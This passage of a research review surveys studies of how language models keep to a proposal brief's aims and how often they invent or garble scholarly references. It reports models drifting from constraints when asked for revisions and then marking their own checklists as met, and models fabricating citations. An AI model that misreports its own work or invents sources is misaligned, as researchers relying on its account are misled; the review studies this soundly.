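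Tracing the aims through a text shows things these scores miss. Liu and colleagues print all four proposals for one brief, on whether certain fields could have driven inflation, the rapid expansion of the early universe. The brief requires comparing the massive and massless versions of two theories, Proca and SU(2) Yang–Mills, to see how adding a mass changes the result. The human proposal makes that comparison for Proca but compares the massive SU(2) theory only with Proca. The Claude and DeepSeek proposals both plan to compare massive and massless versions.

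On the other hand, all three AI plans include calculating traces that astronomers could observe, and ChatGPT's and Claude's plans also include testing these against satellite data. The brief asks for neither. The AI plans take 12 to 20 months, compared with 12 to 16 weeks for the human plan. All four plans also check whether the solutions are stable. The brief doesn't ask for this either, but a physicist would probably accept it as part of the question because an unstable solution might not sustain the expansion. A checker who didn't know this might count it as an unrequested aim.

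### Do other tests measure faithfulness?

*Using ChatGPT to Evaluate the Methodological Components of Research Proposals* (Tran and Nguyen, 2025) measures the match between aims and methods more directly, but it tests the model as a grader, not a writer. ChatGPT-4o twice graded 37 proposals by English majors at a Vietnamese university, and two lecturers agreed on their own score for each item. The table shows agreement as weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

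| What the item asks | Agreement with lecturers | Agreement between ChatGPT's two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Does the proposal state its approach (quantitative, qualitative or mixed)? | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Can that approach answer the research question? | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Can the research design answer it? | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Can the data collection techniques answer it? | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Does the research question match the title? | 0.07 | 0.40 |

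ChatGPT-4o agreed with the lecturers fairly well on whether a proposal stated its approach, but much less on whether the methods would work. Kappa, the measure of agreement, can also be low when most proposals get the same score, so the lowest values may partly reflect how similar the proposals were. The model dates from 2024, and a newer one might do better.

If evaluators plant the faults in a text themselves, they know what a grader should find. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) introduced 42 kinds of fault into six real applications to a British research funder. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, reviewed the applications and picked up only 21% of the faults. It did best on mismatches with the aims of the funding call, averaging 0.41 out of 1, and worst on faults of clarity, such as vague methods, averaging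 0.06.

The result for aims may be too favourable. Thorne and colleagues created those mismatches by rewriting the call and leaving the proposal unchanged, and they suspect the model detected them because it was trained on many ordinary calls. A closer test of faithfulness would delete the comparison of districts from a street-tree proposal and check whether the grader detected the omission. Reviewing the application section by section did seem to help. The model caught 183 of 347 mismatches that way, and 122 of 346 when it read everything at once.

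Hauptman, Copley and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging AI Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Trial Proposals in Dermatology*, started from a brief for a study of ultraviolet treatment for psoriasis in patients with different skin colours. Its three explicit aims were to understand what affects the response, evaluate side effects and compare immune reactions. Ten models each wrote a proposal, and six physicians graded these and a human-written one from 1 to 5. ChatGPT-o1 did best among the models, with 3.5 for accuracy and 4.3 for comprehensiveness. The human proposal got 5.0 for both, although the physicians read it last, which may have led them to grade the models' proposals more generously.

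Accuracy here means correct facts and references, so it measures general quality. Comprehensiveness is closer to faithfulness because it includes whether the required sections are present and complete, including the one on the specific aims. But it also includes the page count and the number of references, and no aim gets its own score, so a proposal that dropped the aim on side effects could get the same mark as one that was two pages short. When the models graded the proposals, their scores averaged 1.9 points higher than the physicians', and Hauptman and colleagues conclude that the models failed to notice entire missing sections.

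The content score that Ren and Wang gave ChatGPT-4o's proposals measures general quality. Of the three grading programs used to produce it, only Study Fetch assesses the research objectives and methodology. Even Study Fetch could not measure whether a proposal kept to its given aims, because the prompt contained only a topic, such as factors affecting the agency of university students. Ren and Wang then gave the marks to ChatGPT and asked for revisions. All six proposals improved, by 4% to 11%, but no one checked whether they still proposed the same research.

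More recent work has the same gap. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) grades proposals on relevance, clarity, specificity, actionability, soundness and impact, and only relevance has much to do with the brief.

### A separate rubric for each question

When a criterion is as broad as relevance, every grader has to work out what the brief required. An expert can do this once, in advance, by writing a rubric for that brief alone. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) does this for deep research agents. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), it has 101 prompts and 2,593 expert-written criteria, or about 26 per prompt.

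Some criteria cover explicit requirements in the prompt. Others cover what a well-informed reader would expect anyway, such as overall trends in a summary of several studies. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. Those weighted ±4 or ±5 are mandatory, and the rest are optional. For the street-tree brief, an expert might assign a weight of 5 to comparing cooling between districts, 2 to discussing tree species and −4 to including a section on air-conditioning bills.

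This can catch both omitted and added aims, but only if the expert thought of them. The mandatory criteria also need a separate score, because in a simple sum two optional items worth 3 points each would more than make up for the missing comparison of districts.

Writing rubrics this way takes a lot of expert time, and other benchmarks are designed to reduce it. DeepResearch Bench II has 9,430 items, which a program extracted from expert-written articles and experts then spent more than 400 hours reviewing. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, which covers 21,400 questions in 75 fields, with about 7.5 items per question. Its items come from both published survey articles and a model's own knowledge. *DEER* (2025) instead applies the same 46 criteria to every report. One of them is "Inclusion of requested items", so the grader has to decide what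 those items are.

*FinResearchBench II* (2026) creates its criteria without expert authors. For 104 questions about finance, it generates many possible criteria and keeps those that give consistent results and separate good systems from bad ones. This is reasonable for ranking products but risky for checking whether a text keeps to its aims, because if every system omits the same aim, the criterion for that aim separates none of them and could drop out of the rubric.

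### Losing the aims during revision

Kruthof tested what happens when researchers keep asking a model for a better draft. Seven models wrote proposals for 38 briefs in 24 fields. Each brief gave an objective, five to eight constraints (such as a budget or a minimum sample) and a few forbidden moves. In one condition the model had a single attempt, and in another it revised its proposal over six turns in response to requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component."

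With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the average score for keeping to the objective fell from 3.99 to 3.64 out of 4, and the average for respecting the constraints fell from 3.77 to 3.45. Unnecessary complexity rose from 0.16 to 1.65. When each request was just "Continue.", the score for the objective was 3.96, so asking for improvements seems to lower the score more than the number of turns does. GPT-5.4 kept to the objective as well after six turns as after one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 0.68 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 0.75, though a length limit cut off some of Sonnet's replies.

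When asked after the fifth turn to restate the brief's objective, constraints and forbidden moves, the models were about 97% accurate. Yet Llama 3.3 70B stretched or broke at least one constraint in 93% of its revised proposals, and GPT-5.4 did so in 8%. These rates depend heavily on the judge. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, its own rate was 42% and Sonnet's was the highest, at 99%.

In most of these cases, Claude judged that the proposal had stretched a constraint rather than broken it. Human raters were stricter, finding a clear violation in 2 of 26 proposals written in a single attempt and in 15 of 41 written after repeated requests for improvement.

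Asking the model to check its own work did not help. The proposals ended with a checklist of constraints. When the list included a constraint that the judge considered stretched or broken, the model marked it as met in 223 of 229 cases and never flagged a problem. A reminder of the brief halfway through helped Qwen3-235B, whose rate fell from 55% to 36%, but made almost no difference to Llama.

In the cases that Kruthof examined, the models almost never pointed out that a request for one more component conflicted with the original brief, which still applied. One could object that the models were only following instructions, and a researcher who asks for another component may well accept a broader study, but the models could still have mentioned the conflict.

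Revision can also damage a text when no one asks for new content. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting a ledger by category and then merging it again. After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost or corrupted a quarter of the content on average. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored nearly the same after two edits (91.5 and 91.1 out of 100), but after 20 edits GPT-5 scored 48.3 and Kimi K2.5 scored 64.1. The documents were recipes, accounts, code and the like, so the test does not measure how often a research aim disappears. The results do suggest that tracing the aims once, in an early draft, is not enough.

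## How often do chat models invent references, and how is that checked?

In tests without web search, chat models have invented between a tenth and nearly all of the references that evaluators asked for. The rate depends on the model, the subject, the wording of the request and what the evaluators count as invented. Most evaluators search scholarly databases for each reference and count it as invented if they find nothing similar.

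In 2023 Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were to works that do not exist, as M. Z. Naser recounts in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*. Both models are long out of date, and most later studies use programs to check references.

### A large audit, step by step

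Naser's own audit, from March 2026, has four steps.

1. Ask for references. Ten models received the same prompts on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and language processing and AI. One prompt asked for the most important papers on a topic, and another for the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025. Each prompt ran three times. The instructions called for at least eight papers per answer, and only papers that the model was confident exist.
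2. Extract them. A program found the references in each answer and split them into authors, title, journal, year and DOI. There were 69,557.
3. Look them up. The program searched for each one in CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, three databases of scholarly publications.
4. Score the match. The program compared the reference with the records it found and gave it a score from 0 to 100.

> match score = 100 × (0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement)

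Title similarity is the percentage of distinct words across the two titles that appear in both. A score of 80 or more is a "confirmed" match, and one from 65 to 79 is a "probable" match. In the headline rates, only confirmed matches count as real, and all other references count as hallucinated.

Suppose a real article is titled "How street trees lower afternoon air temperature in dry cities", and a model leaves out the word "dry". The titles share nine of ten words, so the title similarity is 0.9. If the model names all the authors correctly but gives the wrong year, the score is 100 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) = 74. This is only a probable match, so the reference counts as hallucinated, although anyone searching for the title would find the article.

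The table shows the results, with the rate at the headline cut-off of 80 and at a looser one of 65.

| Model | References | Confirmed as real | Hallucinated (cut-off 80) | Hallucinated (cut-off 65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 3,149 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 2,526 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 6,023 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 5,393 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
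| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 4,282 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 3,592 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 4,120 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 3,964 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 4,531 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 2,949 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The choice of cut-off matters more than most differences between models. Across all ten models, the rate is 42% at the strict cut-off and 17% at the looser one. The ranking also changes, with Llama 4 Maverick moving from fourth place to second and Kimi K2.5 replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 at the bottom.

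The lower figure is probably closer to the share of works that don't exist. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 225 of the references, 75 from each band of scores. It classified all 75 confirmed references as real, along with 71 of the 75 probable ones and 8 of the 75 that scored below 65. If those shares hold for the whole audit, about 17% of the references are not real. Most of the others counted as hallucinated in the headline rate would be real works with errors in the title, authors or year.

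### Which references do the rates cover?

Naser also reports rates of 74.1% for requests for recent work and 55.0% for requests for foundational work. These figures cannot cover the same references as the table, because the overall rate would then lie between them, and the table's is 42%.

The paper does not explain the gap, but its appendix suggests a cause. The totals in the table seem to include references from a further task, in which the models picked the five most relevant papers from a list of real papers on a topic. Each model gave 1,515 responses, or five batches of 303 (101 topics, three times each). One batch was a control, two would be the requests for recent and foundational work, and the remaining two would be the lists. A model that followed the instructions would then give at least 606 × 8 = 4,848 references from memory and 606 × 5 = 3,030 from the lists, for a total of at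 least 7,878. GPT-4o-mini gave 7,824 and Mistral Small 3 gave 7,976.

If this is right, the strict cut-off makes the rates in the table too high, while the picks from lists make them too low. The uncertainty is greatest for GPT-5-mini, which appears to do best. It gave only 3,555 references, so if it made all 3,030 picks, 525 came from memory. Its 406 unconfirmed references (11.4%) could all be among those 525, which would make 77% of them unconfirmed, or most of the 406 could be picks that the program failed to match. The 11.4% is therefore a poor measure of how often GPT-5-mini invents references from memory.

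The control has a similar problem. Naser concludes that asking for citations causes the fabrication, because the models gave no formal citations when the prompts did not ask for any. But the control prompts told the models not to cite specific papers, authors or references, so the result mainly shows that the models followed this instruction. It doesn't show how often a model adds references when the prompt doesn't mention them.

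### When does a wrong detail make a reference false?

Other studies use different rules for deciding whether a reference is real.

In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (2024), Chelli, Descamps and colleagues gave chat models the selection criteria from 11 systematic reviews of shoulder injuries and asked for matching studies. They checked each reference's title, first author and year, and counted it as hallucinated if at least two of these were wrong. The hallucination rates were 39.6% for GPT-3.5, 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.4% for Bard, the predecessor of Gemini.

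Tang and colleagues asked for seven details of each reference, including the volume and page numbers. They accepted a reference if the title was at least 80% right and one other detail matched, or if the title was wrong but three other details matched a real article.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, compared only the titles, letter by letter, and required a similarity above 0.9 for a match. They chose this threshold by running the same program on published papers, where only 0.4% of references scored 0.9 or lower. About half of the references from chat models scored that low.

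A stricter approach is to check every detail separately. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first checked whether each reference's title belonged to a real paper, then whether the DOI or PubMed number (an identifier for biomedical papers) led to that paper. If both were right, they also compared the journal, year and authors with the paper's record.

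These rules can lead to different results for the same reference. The first example below cites the article on street trees but leaves out a word and gives the wrong year. The second has the right title, year and DOI, but all the listed authors are invented.

| Study | Missing word, wrong year | Invented authors |
|---|---|---|
| Naser | Hallucinated (score of 74) | Real (score of 80) |
| Chelli and colleagues | Depends on whether one missing word makes the title wrong | Real |
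| Tang and colleagues | Real | Real |
| Xu and colleagues | Real | Real |
| Topaz and colleagues | Real, but not correct in every field | Real, but not correct in every field |

Only the last study's method would detect an error in the second reference, and such errors are common. Among the references that Topaz and colleagues traced to a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the model had typically named the first author correctly and made up the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers about equally often (77.6% and 76.6% of responses), but every detail was correct in 54.6% of Opus's responses and only 19.9% of Sonnet's.

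Databases also have gaps, so failing to find a work doesn't prove that it doesn't exist. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* therefore adds a third label, "unresolved", for references with middling scores. Its score is similar to Naser's, with a small weight for the journal. Between 36% and 61% of the references were unresolved, depending on the model and prompt. When people checked 35 of these by hand, they found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, while the other 15 remained uncertain. Excluding unresolved references would therefore miss many fabrications, and counting them all as fabricated would mislabel some real works.

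Two studies compared their automatic checks with human judgment. Xu and colleagues manually reviewed 400 references that their program had accepted and 400 that it had rejected, and found 8 mistakes, all among the rejected ones. The verdicts of the program that Tang and colleagues used matched those of human raters on 86 of 100 references. Tang and colleagues searched only one database, Semantic Scholar, while Xu and colleagues also ran a general web search when the databases had no match. Adding a web search takes more work but is less likely to wrongly reject reports and other works that databases often miss.

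### Why isn't the error rate enough?

In the table above, GPT-5-mini has a much lower error rate than DeepSeek V3.1, at 11.4% against 28.9%. But it also gave far fewer references. Naser confirmed 3,149 of GPT-5-mini's references as real and 6,023 of DeepSeek's. A researcher who plans to check every reference and wants as many leads as possible might prefer DeepSeek, while someone with little time for checking would have fewer false ones to remove with GPT-5-mini. (The picks from lists presumably add about 3,000 real references to each total, so from memory alone the difference in numbers may be greater still.)

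A model can also lower its fabrication rate by declining to answer. Topaz and colleagues gave 26 models 69 passages from biomedical papers, each with one reference missing, and asked for the full reference. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2% of responses, but it declined in 52.1%. It fabricated 21.3% of the references it did supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated 13.0%.

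For every 100 requests, Opus 4.8 named a real paper about 38 times, invented one 10 times and declined 52 times. Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier about 77 times and invented one 13 times. Which model is better depends on how much harm a false reference does and how likely someone is to catch it. Declining is sensible when the model would otherwise invent a reference, but Opus 4.8 may have declined some requests for papers it could have named correctly.

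Kalai and colleagues pointed out that most tests reward guessing. A fabrication rate instead rewards declining, because a model that always declined would score 0%. A fair test should therefore report how many references are correct, how many are false and how often the model declines. It should also specify whether the rate of false references is a share of all requests or only of the references given.

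The prompt also affects this. Topaz and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of the time, more than any other model except Opus 4.8. In Naser's audit, whose prompt required at least eight papers, the same model had the highest error rate. The studies differ in many other ways, but a required minimum makes it hard for a cautious model to list only the references it can recall accurately.

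### Recent papers and unfamiliar subjects

All ten models in Naser's audit did 12 to 24 percentage points worse when the prompt asked for recent work. Naser's explanation is that foundational papers appear repeatedly in the training text, while new ones appear rarely or came out after training ended.

Two other studies had similar results. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian asked four models for evidence on 144 questions, with five references for each. When they limited the publication years, typically to the last five years up to 2025, the share of references that their program could confirm fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. At most 2.6% of the references fell outside the date range, so checking only the dates would have missed most of the unconfirmed ones.

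Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. Of the references dated 2000, 27.6% were invalid, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. The models came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so they could have learned little or nothing about papers from 2025. These rates combine runs with and without web search, in equal numbers, but Xu and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two.

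The rate of invented references also varies by subject. In the same study, the average rate ranged from 28.8% for language processing to 80.2% for digital libraries. Even DeepSeek V3.1, the best model overall, ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in miscellaneous topics. Naser likewise found the lowest rate in language processing and AI (26.6%) and the highest in structural engineering (50.1%), where more of the literature is behind paywalls and less of it is likely to be in the training text.

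Fabrication rates can vary widely even within one field. Naser cites an experiment by Linardon and colleagues (2025), who asked GPT-4o for literature on mental health. It fabricated 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. A test on popular topics will therefore underestimate how often a model invents references for a researcher in a small field, who may also find the mistakes harder to notice.

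The subject cannot explain everything. Two models appear in both Naser's audit and *GhostCite*, and the results don't line up:

| Model | Naser, cut-off 80 | Naser, cut-off 65 | *GhostCite* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% | 14.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% | 45.8% |

With the looser cut-off, the figures for DeepSeek nearly match, but those for Llama differ more. The studies also asked for different numbers of references and used different prompts. Xu and colleagues gave the models example papers to show the required format, and for topics in AI, Grok 4 pieced together most of its references from those examples, all of them invalid. The prompt was at least part of the cause, and different wording might have given a better result.

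### Does it help to demand citations?

In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) generated 36 academic documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and checked the references against three databases. Stricter citation requirements, such as telling the model to support every statement with a source, were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such requirements, the more common fault was a claim with no reference at all. Thirty-six documents, spread over four systems and several kinds of prompt, are enough to suggest a pattern but too few to measure it precisely.

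In *Paper Pilot* (2026), two models had to write drafts with citations, including on subtopics planted as traps, for which they had no suitable source. GPT-4o-mini covered all 60 of its traps in confident prose without citing anything. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to cite, but 34 of the 135 different citations it gave (25.2%) were fabricated. Of these, 27 paired a real preprint server identifier with invented authors. One identifier, cited as a 2011 paper by "Kwiatkowska et al.", led to an unrelated bioinformatics article.

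An evaluator who counted only false references would rate GPT-4o-mini higher here, although its drafts are no better supported. A test of references from memory should therefore also count claims that need a source but lack one. It would have been better for the model to note that a source was missing.

Adding requirements to a prompt can sometimes improve a model's references. When Zhao, Tang and Qian asked for an overview of several approaches with eight references, instead of one paragraph with five, Claude Sonnet's share of confirmed references rose from 38.1% to 47.5%. The share for Qwen 2.5 14B, a much smaller model, fell from 9.0% to 2.0%. Asking for an overview may lead a model to cite well-known works, which helps only if the model has learned enough of them.

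Tang and colleagues also found that the models gave better references when they wrote a literature review than when they only listed ten papers. The table shows the share of references that passed their check.

| Model | List of references | References in a review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.6% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.3% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | 21.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 12.3% | 28.9% |
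| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 20.6% | 26.4% |

Tang and colleagues suggest that the text and the references constrain each other, so a model discussing a study is more likely to recall a real one. However, the prompts also differed. The models received only a title and keywords for the list, but for the review they also received the abstract, which may have helped them recall relevant papers. GPT-5 was tested on reviews published in 2025 and the other models on reviews published in 2023, so the results do not show that GPT-5 is worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer reviews often cover newer subjects, which are harder for any model working from memory.

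### Can one spot a fake without a database?

Naser proposes asking several models the same question and keeping only the works that at least three of them name. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5% matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of titles from two models and 95.6% of titles from three or more. Repeating the question to a single model has a similar effect. Of the references that came up at least twice in three attempts, 88.9% were real, compared with 28.6% of those that came up once.

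This works because models rarely invent the same reference twice. Topaz and colleagues found further evidence of this. In 50 of their 69 passages, the missing reference was one they had earlier identified as fabricated in a published paper. When the models fabricated a reference for one of these passages, it was usually different from the one in the published paper.

The gain may be smaller than it appears from Naser's figures. If they include references that the models picked from lists, some of the agreement arose because all ten models were choosing from the same real papers. The filter also favours famous works. For most models, the typical confirmed reference had 600 to 1,100 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in these fields. The filter would remove a recent or specialised study that only one model cited, and literature reviews often need such studies.

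Naser also trained a program to recognise false references from their wording alone. When given one real and one hallucinated reference, it rated the hallucinated one as more suspicious about 88% of the time. The hallucinated references listed fewer authors, and only 5% of them contained "et al.", compared with 22% of the real ones. Because the strict cut-off determined which references were labelled as hallucinated in training, the program may partly be detecting careless references to real works. It can help decide which references to check first, but it can't replace checking them.

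Asking a chat model whether a reference is real also seems to be a poor way to check it. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models with web search enabled to judge 100 references from published papers, half of them valid. On average the models were right 38% of the time. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, so the models may have followed some misleading cue or had trouble with the task itself. The result also casts some doubt on Naser's validation, which relied on GPT-4.1-mini to decide which references were real.

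### What about newer models?

Naser's audit provides little evidence about the best models, even those available when it came out. Most of the ten models tested are small or older versions, as names like "mini", "nano" and "Haiku" indicate. Naser deliberately left out GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and models that specialise in reasoning.

Larger models seem to cite more reliably. In both families where Naser could compare two sizes of the same generation, the larger model had the lower error rate. Topaz and colleagues found that, for every developer with models of different sizes in the test, the smallest gave the fewest traceable references. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave traceable references in 13.1% of responses and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 34.6%. Newer models are not always better. The error rate fell from 45.3% to 11.4% between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini but rose from 48.8% to 56.8% between Claude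 Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, though the same doubts apply about what those rates include.

The study by Topaz and colleagues is more current, with tests from April and July 2026 and models released as late as May. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of responses contained a fabricated reference and 14.9% were correct in every detail. For the five models released in 2026, the figures were 35.3% and 31.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of fully correct responses, at 54.6%, and GPT-5.5's rate was 48.1%. The newer models clearly did better, though part of the gain may come from more recent training text. The researchers did not check whether the papers supported the passages, so a real but irrelevant paper counted as a success.

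There appears to be no published audit of scholarly references for GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. Two sources suggest that the newest models may do much better. Vladimir Gubailovsky's Russian-language article *AI Models No Longer Invent References, but Flatter More and More* (November 2026) describes a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models have changed over time. According to the article, the newest models hardly ever cite nonexistent works.

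The other is *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law. Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.2 cited 4,940 sections of law and invented one. Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692, and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2%. These rates are far below any in the studies of scholarly references, but a real section of law is also easier to cite than a real journal article. There are far fewer laws than articles, and because a law numbers its sections in order, even a guess will often match a real one.

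## What does web search fix, and which reference errors remain?

Chat models with web search rarely invent works, but they still get many details of real works wrong, and some of their links don't work. Two studies from April 2026 measured these errors, one by checking each field of bibliographic records and the other by checking web addresses.

### The records of 931 real papers

In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, for the BibTeX records of 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. BibTeX is a file format that gives each detail of a reference its own field. Each request contained only the title and one or two authors, about what a researcher would give an assistant. Every paper was real, so the test measures metadata errors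 and provides little evidence of how often models invent works.

The papers fell into three groups:

- Popular: 393 of the most cited papers from 2010 to 2022.
- Little cited: 347 papers from 2015 to 2025, each in the bottom quarter of its journal or conference for citations.
- Recent: 191 papers from 2025 and 2026, most of them newer than the models' training data.

A program checked up to nine fields per record (publication type, authors, title, year, journal or conference, volume, issue, pages and DOI) against scholarly databases. An LLM judge handled the 6.4% of fields that the program couldn't settle. Each cell in the table shows the share of correct fields, then the share of records with no errors.

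| Papers | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 91.7% / 60.3% | 93.4% / 68.2% | 93.1% / 64.1% |
| Little cited | 81.4% / 42.7% | 77.8% / 49.0% | 86.8% / 49.6% |
| Recent | 56.9% / 23.0% | 54.7% / 28.8% | 83.4% / 39.3% |
| All | 81.4% / 46.1% | 80.4% / 53.0% | 88.9% / 53.6% |

The three models got 83.6% of fields right, but only 50.9% of records had every field correct. Field accuracy fell from 92.7% for popular papers to 65.0% for recent ones. The drop was largest for page numbers, from 93.2% to 41.4%.

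Of all fields, 10.1% were missing and 6.3% were wrong or only partly right. The difference matters to a researcher because a wrong DOI can send readers to another paper, while a missing issue number is a nuisance.

The program behind the 50.9% figure was strict about titles but lenient about authors. It counted a record as faulty even for small differences in the wording or formatting of a title, and these account for most of the title errors. But it checked only the first author's surname. When it had to match every surname, author-field accuracy fell from 90.7% to 79.6%. About a quarter of the newly failed records differed only in how they wrote a name, but many others left out co-authors.

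### How can 84% of fields be right in only half the records?

A record is fully correct only if every field in it is. The study had 23,103 fields to check in 2,793 records, or about 8.3 per record. If each field had an 83.6% chance of being right, regardless of the others, the share of flawless records would be:

> 0.836^8.3 ≈ 0.23

This is less than half of the actual 50.9%, because errors tend to occur together. At the opposite extreme, if every faulty record were wrong in all its fields, 83.6% of the records would be flawless.

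This also explains why, in the table, Gemini got more fields right than Claude (88.9% against 80.4%) but had almost the same share of flawless records. Claude's faulty records averaged about 3.4 wrong or missing fields, and Gemini's about 2.0. Gemini's would therefore take less work to repair, but a researcher who discards every faulty record would do about equally well with either model.

### The wrong paper or the wrong detail

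Some errors predict others. When the first author was wrong, the title was also wrong 71% of the time, but when the title was wrong, the first author was wrong only 33% of the time. When the journal or conference was wrong, the DOI was also wrong 98% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that there are two kinds of failure.

In one remaining error, the model returns the record of a different paper. When asked for a 2016 conference abstract from the *Journal of Clinical Oncology* about where cancer returns after the removal of a kidney and ureter, GPT-5 returned a plausible-looking record for an article from the *International Journal of Urology* with the same first author, year and disease.

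In the other, the model finds the right paper but gets a detail wrong. Gemini's record for a well-known 2012 paper on social networks had the right title, authors, year, conference and page count, but gave the pages as 539–547 instead of 548–556.

Of the 1,372 faulty records, 895 had one or two wrong fields, and only 14 had three or more fields that clearly came from another paper. The remaining 463 had several errors of other kinds. Fourteen may be an undercount, since the judge labelled some details of the urology article as invented. But the first author was wrong in only about 250 records, so confusion with another paper probably doesn't explain most of the clustering.

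Blank records may explain more of it. Every BibTeX record has to state its type, such as article or book. The type was right in 91.1% of cases and labelled as invented in 3.7%, so about 5% of responses seem to have had no type. In these, the model presumably returned no usable record, so every field counted as missing. Rao and Callison-Burch confirm that this happened in 23 responses where Gemini or Claude had not searched.

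They suggest that checking the author, journal and year is enough to catch a substituted paper, but checking the title as well is safer. In the urology example, the first author and year match, and of the three only the journal differs. None of these checks would catch Gemini's wrong page numbers, which have to be compared with the publisher's record.

### Which version of a paper is the right one?

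Many papers appear first as a preprint and later in a journal, with a different year, DOI and page numbers. Of the quantum computing papers originally sampled for the study, 45% had both versions. A model that cites the preprint has cited a real document, so it would be unfair to mark the year as wrong.

Rao and Callison-Burch therefore accepted a field if it matched any version they had found. This avoids penalising a legitimate choice of version, but it can hide a mistake. Suppose the street-tree article came out as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2024. A record with the year 2023 and the journal's name, volume and pages would pass because each field matches one of the versions, even though no version has all of those details.

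The rule also fails when the databases haven't linked the preprint to the article. In those cases, the LLM judge tended to treat the preprint's DOI as a different paper's, while a human checker recognised it as the same work. The two disagreed on 29 of the 76 DOIs they both labelled. This hardly affects the overall result, because the program settled most fields without the judge.

### Why are recent papers still difficult?

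The models searched the web for 97.4% of all papers and at least as often for recent ones. GPT-5 consulted a median of 50 sources per record, compared with 10 for Claude and 8 for Gemini, but was far less accurate than Gemini on recent papers.

Rao and Callison-Burch argue that the models rely heavily on memory even when they search, often finding the right paper but then reconstructing its record from memory instead of copying it. This fits the results for popular papers, but it remains unproven because the companies don't reveal which details a model copied and which it recalled.

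Search engines may also be slow to index new papers. GPT-5's training data ends in October 2024, so it could not have memorised the AI papers from 2025 or 2026. But it got 59.7% of fields right for the 2025 papers and only 34.6% for the 2026 papers. Memory can't explain that difference, which suggests that part of the problem is what the search returns.

### Fetching the record from a database

A system can export bibliographic records directly from a database so that the model doesn't have to write them. Rao and Callison-Burch cite an experiment by Stefan Szeider (February 2026) in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find 104 computer science papers from obscured descriptions. With web search alone, 28.2% of its records were perfect, compared with 82.7% when the system exported them from DBLP, a computer science database. When Claude wrote out the DBLP record itself, it dropped the DOI, volume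 and pages 36.5% of the time.

Rao and Callison-Burch built a similar tool called clibib. Given a DOI or other identifier, it fetches the record through Zotero, a reference manager that draws on several scholarly databases. They tried it in two ways:

- During writing: the model can call clibib while it searches, and decides for itself what to look up.
- As a separate step: the model first writes a record using web search. A program then fetches the database record, and the model revises its own version field by field if the titles match.

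| Share of fields right | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 81.4% | 80.4% | 88.9% |
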